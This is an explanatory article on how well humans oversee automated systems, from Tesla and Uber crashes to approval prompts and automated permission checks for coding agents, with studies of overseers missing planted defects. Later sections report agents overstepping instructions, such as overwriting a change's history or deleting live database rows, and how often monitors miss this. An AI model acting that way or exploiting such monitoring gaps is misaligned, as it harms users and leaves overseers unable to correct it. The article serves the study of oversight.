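It also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop checking a system because it usually works. She was on her second lap of a route that Uber's cars had already driven about 50,000 times. Uber required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, which would be hard to keep up for a whole shift. The company had earlier cut the crew from two people to one, and it rarely reviewed footage from the camera pointed at the operator.

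Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic brakes, which both companies considered incompatible with the test system. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Automatic braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed its sensors would work perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

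In the same simulation, Volvo's warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. At that speed, and with the hardest braking police thought the road allowed, the operator would have had to brake fully within about 1.3 seconds of the warning to stop short of the pedestrian. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, drivers using level 2 systems took an average of 2.14 seconds to take over. Automatic braking was therefore much more likely than the warning to prevent the collision.

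### Tesla's supervised systems

Like Autopilot, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a level 2 system. When the US regulator NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in 2024, it concluded from hundreds of crashes that Tesla's methods of keeping drivers engaged were too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely. Most of the evidence from 2026 is much more limited.

US carmakers must report a fatal crash to NHTSA if a level 2 system was active within 30 seconds of the impact. In July 2026 Tesla reported a record 236 driver-assistance crashes, four of them fatal, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). The count doesn't account for miles driven, so it can't show whether the systems are getting more dangerous or more people are using them.

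Tesla redacts much of what it reports. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, therefore began matching the entries to local news about crashes. Several of the cases came out in autumn 2026:

- In Buena Vista, New Jersey, a Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man. Tesla's data confirm that driver assistance was active, as Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports.
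- In Vineland, New Jersey, a Model Y crossed the median on 22 August and hit an SUV head-on, killing its driver. Police described a driver who lost control. Tesla's report lists the system as "Verified Engaged", according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*.
- In Mesa, Arizona, a Model 3 was standing still on a freeway with driver assistance active when another vehicle fatally rear-ended it. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, describes a nearly identical death in Florida weeks earlier.

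In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more cases from the same kind of records.

Tesla's reports establish that the system was on, but not that it caused the crash or that the driver was inattentive. In Buena Vista, the car may have missed the sign while the driver looked elsewhere, or the driver may have been pressing the accelerator. In the freeway cases, the driver would have had to notice that the car was stopping for no good reason and make it go, which is an unusual correction. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla redacted its explanation of why the two cars were standing still. The redaction is not evidence of a defect, but it stops outsiders from checking whether the driver had any chance to step in.

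The June 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, shows that calling a driving system "engaged" can be misleading. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, confirms that the driver had Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on before he overrode it by flooring the accelerator. The car went straight at a junction where the road required a turn, and was doing more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it hit the house.

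A count of crashes with driver assistance active would include this one, although the driver's foot was controlling the speed. A police report that a driver "lost control", as in Vineland, doesn't rule out that the software played a part.

Other claims about the Katy crash are still allegations. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that the driver told police he had passed out while using Autopilot, and that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, although the same article states that the agency blamed the driver and not the software. The NTSB's data show the pedal's position but not why it was pressed. Police arrested the driver for manslaughter on 1 July, and he had not entered a plea by mid-July, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to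 100% before hitting house* (2026).

The operators in Tempe and San Antonio did too little, but the driver in Katy, for whatever reason, did something that made the car far more dangerous. A designer could guard against that by limiting the driver's override, such as blocking full acceleration towards a house, but would then have to be sure the car never mistakes an open road for a building.

### Making drivers pay attention

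Carmakers monitor drivers to try to keep them ready to step in. Some cars detect the small forces that a hand applies to the steering wheel. Others use a camera to track the driver's eyes and head. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives increasingly insistent warnings.

Wheel sensors are cruder than cameras. Autopilot users in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* complained that the car told them to put their hands on the wheel when their hands were already there. One said the car would then switch off the assistance, which could itself cause an accident if the driver wasn't paying attention. A wheel sensor also can't detect where the driver is looking. Cameras are better at this, but in San Antonio the camera worked, the car warned the driver twice, and he still did not brake.

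United Nations Regulation No. 171, in force since 2024, covers level 2 systems, which it calls "driver control assistance systems". In countries that apply it, the car must check that the driver is engaged, escalate its warnings if not, and have a planned response for a driver who ignores them. Manufacturers must guard against foreseeable misuse and must not give drivers a false idea of what the system can do.

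The regulation addresses several of the failures in Tempe and San Antonio. It does much less about the test-track drivers who crashed with their eyes on the obstacle and their hands on the wheel. A camera can measure where drivers look, but it can't easily detect whether they understand that they need to act. *Preface to the Special Issue*, which introduces a collection of research on driver monitoring, lists two common problems that are also hard to observe: drivers misunderstand what the system can do, and they lose track of which mode it is in.

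Drivers can also come to rely on the monitoring itself. They may assume all is well when no warning appears, although the camera monitors the driver, not the road.

A more direct test would copy the track experiment. The manufacturer would have ordinary drivers take a long, uneventful trip, then present a hazard that the car does not react to, and count how many drivers respond in time. As with the shopping agent, if 59 drivers were tested and all responded in time, the manufacturer could be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 5%. Even 5% may be far too high if the car often leaves such hazards to the driver. The drivers in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* would have failed this test by a wide margin, though many would have passed a monitor's checks.

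Outsiders currently have little chance of checking how well monitoring works in Tesla's cars. Popa reports that the Dutch file on Tesla's driver assistance and the reasons for the freeway stops in the American data are both sealed. If a company's safety case depends on drivers stepping in, the evidence that they do ought to be public.

### A car with no pedals

Tesla has also taken the opposite approach with its Cybercabs, putting a small number into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. These cars have no permanently attached brake pedal, accelerator, steering wheel or mirrors, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

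Tesla therefore can't leave the rider any part of the driving. She may sleep, watch television or drink, all of which would be dangerous in a supervised Tesla. Tesla needs a safeguard that works without her, such as a separate braking system, in case the software fails to recognize a stopped car. Other road users still share the safety burden, as they do around any car.

Removing the pedals takes away a safeguard that works some of the time, and it doesn't improve the software. A Cybercab's software therefore has to be much better at avoiding crashes than the software in a supervised car, whose driver catches most of its mistakes. NHTSA has not ruled on whether it is. On the day the service began, the agency opened an audit of how Tesla certified that the cars meet federal safety standards, including whether Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards don't apply to a car like this.

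## Whether people catch the mistakes of language-model agents

In experiments, people overseeing language-model agents have missed most of the dangerous commands and hidden mistakes that researchers planted for them to find. Yet overseeing these agents ought to be easier than supervising a car, whose mistakes a driver may have only two seconds to correct. An agent can often wait for an answer, so when a coding agent asks for permission to run a command, its user can spend ten minutes finding out what the command does.

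### The jobs that agents leave to users

The overseer of a language-model agent is usually just its user, who may have to:

- approve individual commands before the agent runs them
- review the agent's plan before it starts
- watch the agent work and take over if something goes wrong
- check the finished result.

Users can also set limits in advance. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) covers 59 academic papers and 21 agent products as of April 2026 and sorts the safeguards into five types.

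| Safeguard | What the user does | Products that have it | Papers that study it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope settings | Chooses which folders, tools and networks the agent may use | 16 | 4 |
| Approval prompts | Allows or refuses each sensitive action | 15 | 5 |
| Written policies | Writes rules for the agent to follow | 14 | 13 |
| Trust labels | Marks which sources of data the agent may trust | 0 | 8 |
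| Intent checks | Nothing, because a model judges whether each action fits the request | 0 | 5 |

The three types of permission control in use all have weaknesses. Approval prompts block each sensitive action until someone consents, but a single request to reorganize a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts. Scope settings need less attention, but they tend to loosen because each click on "always allow" widens them and nothing narrows them again. Policies written in ordinary language work only if the agent interprets them correctly and obeys them.

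Wang and colleagues rate approval prompts as strong protection that requires a lot of effort from the user. That rating is a judgement, and it can be right only if people read the prompts. Anthropic relies on the same assumption when its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, makes users responsible for reviewing commands before they approve them.

People also find it hard to set limits in advance. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, had 205 people decide what data an imagined personal assistant could share. Participants often allowed too much or too little. Their choices were consistent enough for a model to predict 85% of them. Using such a model could spare users many prompts, but it would also reproduce their mistakes.

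### Why a high approval rate proves little

Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later Anthropic announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reported 97%. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, which a careful reader would approve too, so these rates alone don't show that hardly anybody reads the prompts.

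Suppose two users each see 10,000 prompts, ten of them dangerous:

| | Careful user | Careless user |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands refused | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Harmless commands refused | 291 of 9,990 | 300 of 9,990 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

Both have the same approval rate. A perfect overseer, who refused all ten dangerous commands and nothing else, would have a higher rate of 99.9%.

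Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. They are evidently willing to push back on a plan, although many may simply prefer a different approach. A plan also describes the whole job in ordinary language, while a command may mean little to someone who has lost track of what the agent is doing.

Many users bypass approval prompts and so lose the chance to catch a mistake before the agent acts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

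This is understandable, because a developer who received 200 prompts a day and spent 20 seconds on each would lose more than an hour, nearly all of it on harmless commands.

### The Claude Code trial

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approval prompts.

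Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text was different, so approving it did no damage. The vendor counted the command as caught if the tester did not approve it. Testers did not have to explain what was wrong or propose anything safer.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with an automated check by a separate model. Its published totals give the full breakdown:

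| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the check caught 89%. With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The testers were also a poor backup for the check, since they refused only 6 of the 116 commands it let through.

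Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with people getting used to clicking "approve". But unless the command appeared at a random point, the later group may have included a larger share of people who click quickly.

The trial is much better evidence than the approval rate, but it doesn't directly measure how people behave at work. Developers working on a company's live systems may be more careful than the testers, who had no files of their own to lose, or less careful, because nobody is evaluating them. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default for many customers.

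The 89% is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Some of these cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so people do sometimes catch overstepping during real work. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, found a higher miss rate when it was unclear what the user had authorized.

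In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent overwrites the change's history. The check has to infer whether the request covered that. This supports Wang and colleagues' argument that people can't be removed entirely, because instructions are often vague and only the user knows what they meant. People may therefore be more useful for stating what they want than for spotting dangerous commands.

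Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the trial because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That is sensible if the reviewer is an expert with time to think, but the typical tester in the trial would have added very little protection.

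### Mistakes that look like success

A dangerous command is at least visible in the prompt, but the overseer has to search for a subtle mistake in an agent's finished work.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to help. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it failed the supplied checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers had warned participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

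Participants readily spotted the visible failures, but fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects that had usable results. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but a participant could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

The researchers traced how far participants got with each defect:

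| Stage | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Looked at a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28. Nearly everyone did some checking. Most failures came at the next stage, when people reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work without deciding what might be wrong. In five cases, the evidence was on the screen but the participant didn't realize what it meant.

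Participants rarely knew they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. An agent will therefore learn very little by asking people whether they are sure.

People who supervise web agents have similar trouble. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In one task, participants and the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with the wrong answer.

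The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely improved, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A clear account of a sensible process can make a mistake in one of its steps easier to miss.

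People can still miss an agent's mistakes when they watch it live. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents that operate websites, some of which had manipulative designs. With the usual split screen, participants had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions, and thirteen said they had to guess why it had made a choice.

People step in when something is plainly wrong. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), users intervened when an agent repeated the same useless action or ignored a requirement, such as a $100 price limit for shoes. Some also took over to prevent a mistake they couldn't undo, particularly if an earlier attempt had gone wrong.

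### What helps people catch mistakes

People catch more of an agent's mistakes when they know the task well. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though these figures are rough because the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that an overseer's knowledge of programming matters more than their knowledge of the agent.

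Expertise reduces automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little scrutiny, but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

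Time matters too, though its effect is harder to measure. Dissanayake's participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have been spent fixing the defect, so giving everyone another five minutes might help less than you'd expect from these figures.

Feedback made a bigger difference. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They made additional checks about as often as before, but chose better what to check. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap, so part of the improvement may come from knowing that the experiment contained one. Ordinary users seldom get feedback this prompt and reliable.

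The benefit of a warning may also be brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the difference holds up, one correct task can be enough to make people less careful again.

Overseers also need information that doesn't come from the agent. The refund test provides this, because the overseer already knows that the answer should be zero. By contrast, one participant in the Magentic-UI study believed the agent's own log, which recorded that it had added three items to a shopping cart, although the cart in the browser contained only two.

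### Physicians with a failing AI

Researchers often suggest that people form their own view before seeing an AI's recommendation, so that it doesn't anchor their thinking. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomized experiment with 48 physicians, reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. The AI was a heart-sound classifier, not a language model, but the overseer's problem is similar.

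Each physician listened to 40 recordings and judged whether they were normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half saw the AI's recommendation before answering. The others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

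The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. By then the AI was always wrong, and there were only two possible answers, so they must have followed its bad advice 42% of the time. Only six of the 48 said afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

Forming a view before seeing the recommendation didn't help the physicians. In the last ten recordings, those who did so were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The initial answers of those who formed a view first were about as accurate as before, so they were switching from correct answers to wrong ones.

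However, the physicians had become less confident in those initial answers. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that when the AI kept disagreeing with them, the physicians doubted themselves more than they doubted the AI. They had no way to settle the disagreement, because the second look gave them only the same recording. By contrast, a programmer who suspects a mistake with refunds can run a test to see who is right.

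In those first ten cases, when the AI was working well, the physicians were also less accurate than the AI (81% against 90%), so they would have done better by accepting all its recommendations. Oversight can therefore introduce errors as well as fail to correct them.

The study has important limits. More than a third of the participants were final-year medical students, and no participant had a patient to examine. Real systems seldom go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases. In the last ten recordings, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different one, as an extra clue that something was broken, so they can't separate the effect of that mismatch from that of the bad advice. The gap between 52% and 65% is weak evidence that forming a view first does harm, but it is a good reason not to rely on that practice as a safeguard.

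Other medical studies disagree about how easily AI sways physicians. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. A language model wrote the explanations in that research, so forming a view first may protect people from a persuasive argument, even if not from self-doubt.

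*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports the most encouraging result. Across 1,680 pairs of diagnoses made before and after advice from a language model, physicians corrected 435 wrong answers and never abandoned a right one. This is more reassuring the more often the model gave bad advice in cases that the physicians had already got right.

People may miss an AI's mistake even when they have direct evidence of it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly labelled as more or less sensitive to a medicine. The medicine worked equally well for both groups, but the physicians struggled to learn this from the outcomes. Programmers who see their code fail get much clearer evidence of a mistake than physicians who have to notice a pattern across many patients.

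### Whether agents erode the skills of their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people get worse at overseeing agents with practice.

They extend Bainbridge's point about fading skills from plant operators to anyone who uses an agent. Overseers have to follow a fast stream of plans, commands and results while doing their own work. When this becomes too much, they take shortcuts, such as trusting a plan because it is well written. Beginners who leave the work to an agent may never develop the skills to notice its mistakes.

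Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use approval as a sign that an agent has done well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident, easily skimmed plans, which make mistakes even harder to notice. The evidence for this is indirect. It includes research showing that users prefer and trust models that flatter them.

The claim that attention fades has good support, including the falling catch rates in the Claude Code trial. But a person who stops reading prompts after the first 50 may read them carefully again the next morning. Lasting loss of skill is a separate claim, and the evidence for it comes mostly from people who used AI to help with their own work.

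The best-known example is a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. According to eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers*, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it afterwards. But the study compared different periods, and some experts think fatigue contributed to the drop. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) also reports early signs of skill loss among software engineers, and a survey in which 77% of US physicians worried about it.

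Dissanayake and colleagues' results fit less well with the argument that using agents quickly erodes the skills needed to oversee them. Participants who often delegated long tasks to agents caught about as many hidden defects as those who didn't. The study was small, though, and good programmers may be keener to use agents, which would hide some of any loss of skill.

Mitchell and colleagues reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent acts and people are expected to authorize what it does. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade describes a different kind of adaptation. He once worried that surgeons trained on keyhole and robotic methods wouldn't know how to open a patient's abdomen when something went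 wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening it.

In Chehade's example, the lost skill stopped mattering because better technology replaced it. The same could happen with agents, and it may have begun for routine approvals, where the automated check far outperformed people. But the years of transition are dangerous because people may lose a skill before they can safely do without it.

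Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues think these are necessary but not enough. The Magentic-UI study supports their view, since its improved display made people faster and more confident but not much more accurate.

They also respond to the claim that well-aligned agents won't need overseers, noting that nobody has yet shown that alignment can remove the need for oversight. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to abolish oversight altogether, but a less convincing defence of approval prompts. An automated check can replace the prompts without being perfect, as long as it catches more mistakes than people do.

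Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, some better supported than others. They recommend that people record their own view before seeing the agent's, but this did not help Schlicker's physicians. The Claude Code data give more support to their proposals to automate checks that need no judgement and to let people review related actions together. Breaks and changes of task could help people stay attentive, and regular practice without AI could help them keep their skills.

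They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the overseer catches them. Anthropic's trial did this once per tester. An employer who did it regularly could see when an overseer's catch rate was falling and give them a rest or more training. Bainbridge worried that staged failures teach operators to distrust the machine, but most of Anthropic's testers were too trusting. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to judge performance. Overseers might also get good at recognizing planted errors while still missing real ones, so the planted errors have to resemble the mistakes the agent makes.

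## How much protection to credit to a person or another safeguard

Once engineers have evidence about how often people step in, they have to decide how much protection to credit to them. Engineers usually express this credit as the factor by which the risk falls. A safeguard that stops nine harms in ten leaves a tenth of the risk, so it reduces the risk tenfold. The testers in the Claude Code trial stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, which reduces the risk by a factor of only about 1.16.

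The more protection engineers credit to people, the less they require of the machine. If the credit is too generous, nobody provides the difference.

### How drivers lower a car's safety rating

Carmakers use ISO 26262, an international standard, to decide how carefully they must guard against faults in a car's electronics. For each fault, engineers rate how badly it could hurt someone (severity), how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous (exposure) and how likely people are to avoid the harm (controllability). The standard defines controllability by "the timely reactions of the driver", as quoted in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026). Engineers may also count on other road users to avoid the accident, according to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020).

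Together, the ratings determine the fault's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. A higher level requires more rigorous design and testing. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut for finding the level by adding the class numbers for severity (at most 3), exposure (at most 4) and controllability (at most 3). A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. With a lower total, the fault needs no ASIL.

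The table shows this for a fault that could kill someone in an everyday driving situation. Such a fault scores 7 before engineers consider the driver. The percentages come from the standard's guidance.

| Controllability class | Drivers who can avoid the harm | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: simply controllable | 99% or more | 8 | ASIL B |
| C2: normally controllable | 90% to 99% | 9 | ASIL C |
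| C3: difficult to control or uncontrollable | Under 90% | 10 | ASIL D |

A carmaker that can argue for C1 instead of C3 therefore lowers the required ASIL by two levels. For comparison, *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists some cases of a car steering itself as ASIL D and a brake-light failure as ASIL B, two levels lower.

In a safety assessment of automated lane centring, NHTSA notes that a fault with the worst severity can still be rated ASIL A, the lowest level, or get no ASIL at all. The rating also depends on which controls the driver still has. The same sideways movement can get a higher ASIL when the steering causes it than when the brakes do, because the driver can still steer if the brakes are faulty but may have only the brakes if the steering is.

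The engineers also have to decide what kind of driver to assume. *On the Application of ISO 26262* describes an average driver in suitable condition with standard training. The driver in the Philadelphia crash, who had been drinking, doesn't fit this description. NHTSA took a more realistic approach and considered level 2 systems separately with an engaged driver and a disengaged one, because some drivers will foreseeably stop paying attention.

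Even attentive drivers may deserve little credit as a safeguard. On the test track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 28% of drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle, which would put that hazard in ISO 26262's class C3. The standard would not strictly apply, though, because it covers malfunctions and the car was working as designed. According to Shinde and colleagues, ISO 21448 covers cars that work as designed but not well enough.

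A safety analysis can't give credit for a driver's help when nobody is available to take over. *On the Application of ISO 26262* expects controllability to become C3 for most automated cars at level 3 and above. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) adds that engineers will have to reanalyse parts carried over from ordinary cars, because those parts inherit stricter requirements. For example, a robotaxi may need better brakes than a car with a driver ready to compensate for them.

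The high classes are also hard to prove. If all 20 test drivers avoid the harm, the engineers can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is above 86%, which is still C3. They would need 29 drivers without a failure to support C2, and 299 to support C1.

Shinde and colleagues propose crediting a driverless car's fallback with this kind of lower bound instead of its observed success rate, and the same rule suits people. The researchers also compare the protection a design is meant to provide with what tests show it can achieve in a particular setting. A car designed to pull onto the hard shoulder can't do so when the shoulder is blocked. Similarly, coping well on a dry track in daylight doesn't justify crediting drivers with the same protection in fog at night.

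### A tenfold credit for answering an alarm

Many petrochemical processes rely on operators for critical control tasks, according to a risk specialist at the UK's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016). The laboratory's parent body, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), regulates workplace safety. It reports that engineers typically assume an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. They therefore credit the operator with a tenfold risk reduction.

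In layer of protection analysis, engineers multiply the frequency of a dangerous event by the chance that each safeguard fails. Suppose a fault would make a tank overflow once every ten years. An alarm warns the operator, who has time to close a valve but fails to do so one time in ten, so the expected frequency falls to once a century. An automatic shut-off that fails one time in a hundred reduces it further, to once in 10,000 years.

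But suppose the fault is a stuck level sensor, and the alarm uses the same sensor. The alarm won't sound, so the engineers can't count on the operator to catch this fault. However good the operator is, the tank will overflow once in 1,000 years, ten times as often as the engineers calculated.

HSE allows a figure better than one in ten only when a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps checking that they work. According to Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm system management procedures*, a company that claims more than a tenfold reduction must treat the whole alarm system, including the operator, as safety equipment with its own reliability rating. The alarm system should then be independent of the equipment that normally controls the process.

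The tenfold credit is a convention for clear alarms that leave an operator enough time to carry out a known response. It doesn't suit a driver who has two seconds and no alarm. Approval prompts seem more suitable because the agent waits for an answer, but nearly every prompt is for a harmless command, whereas a plant alarm normally means that something is wrong. A developer who wants a tenfold credit for approval prompts should have to show that users stop 90% of the dangerous commands.

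### The pilots of the 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. Both had a system called MCAS, which moved the tail's stabilizer to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. On both flights, a false sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing had rated this hazard "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019), the rating depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognize the problem, act immediately to reduce the force on the controls and follow a memorized procedure. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

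The NTSB's report does not define "immediate" in seconds. The US House transportation committee later reported that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, and that one Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten in a simulator.

Boeing tested the hazard by moving the stabilizer in a simulator as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the extra force on the control column and notice the nose dropping. But Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause all this in a real aircraft, so the pilots faced none of its other effects.

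The crews in the accidents also had to deal with those effects. A device called a stick shaker vibrated the captain's control column to warn of a stall. The two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes, which triggered more alerts. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain began to trim it back up roughly 12 seconds after the movement began.

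The Ethiopian crew then apparently did what Boeing expected and used the switches that cut power to the stabilizer's motor. The aircraft was still badly out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, they seem to have switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. On the Indonesian flight, operated by Lion Air, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew kept countering it but didn't fully succeed the last few times.

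A different Lion Air crew had survived the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They turned the power off, turned it back on, and turned it off again for the rest of the flight when the problem returned. Even their response did not match Boeing's assumptions. Three flights are far too few to estimate how often pilots would fail, but they show that a crew could not be relied on to respond immediately.

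As with the stuck level sensor, a single failure both caused the hazard and weakened the safeguard. The false reading activated MCAS and set off the alerts that made it harder for the pilots to work out what was wrong. Boeing had tested how pilots responded to one symptom, then credited them with responding correctly to the whole failure.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, which come down to four demands:

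- Boeing should reassess the 737 MAX with all the alerts that pilots might face, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots may not respond as assumed.
- Other manufacturers of airliners should do the same, and the FAA should alert foreign regulators.
- The FAA should develop sound methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and write them into its rules and guidance.
- The FAA should set standards for systems that help pilots see which problem to deal with first, and require airliners to have them.

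In an NTSB announcement, board chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between what the certification process had assumed about pilots and what these crews experienced. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry had already found no available method for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design.

### What language-model agents are told about other safeguards

Developers of language-model agents also have to decide how much protection to credit to other safeguards and what to tell the agent about them. Unlike an aircraft's stabilizer, an agent may behave differently if it knows about them.

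In its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave and why, Anthropic tells Claude that it is not the only safeguard against misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a separate team that looks for misuse and builds defences. In its announcement of the constitution, Anthropic also listed evaluations, investigations of alignment failures and tools for understanding how models work.

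The announcement gives Claude another reason to rely on people. Anthropic wants Claude to put preserving human oversight above its own ethical judgement, because a model may have mistaken beliefs, flawed values or a poor understanding of the context. A model may not notice that its values are flawed, so someone else must be able to stop it.

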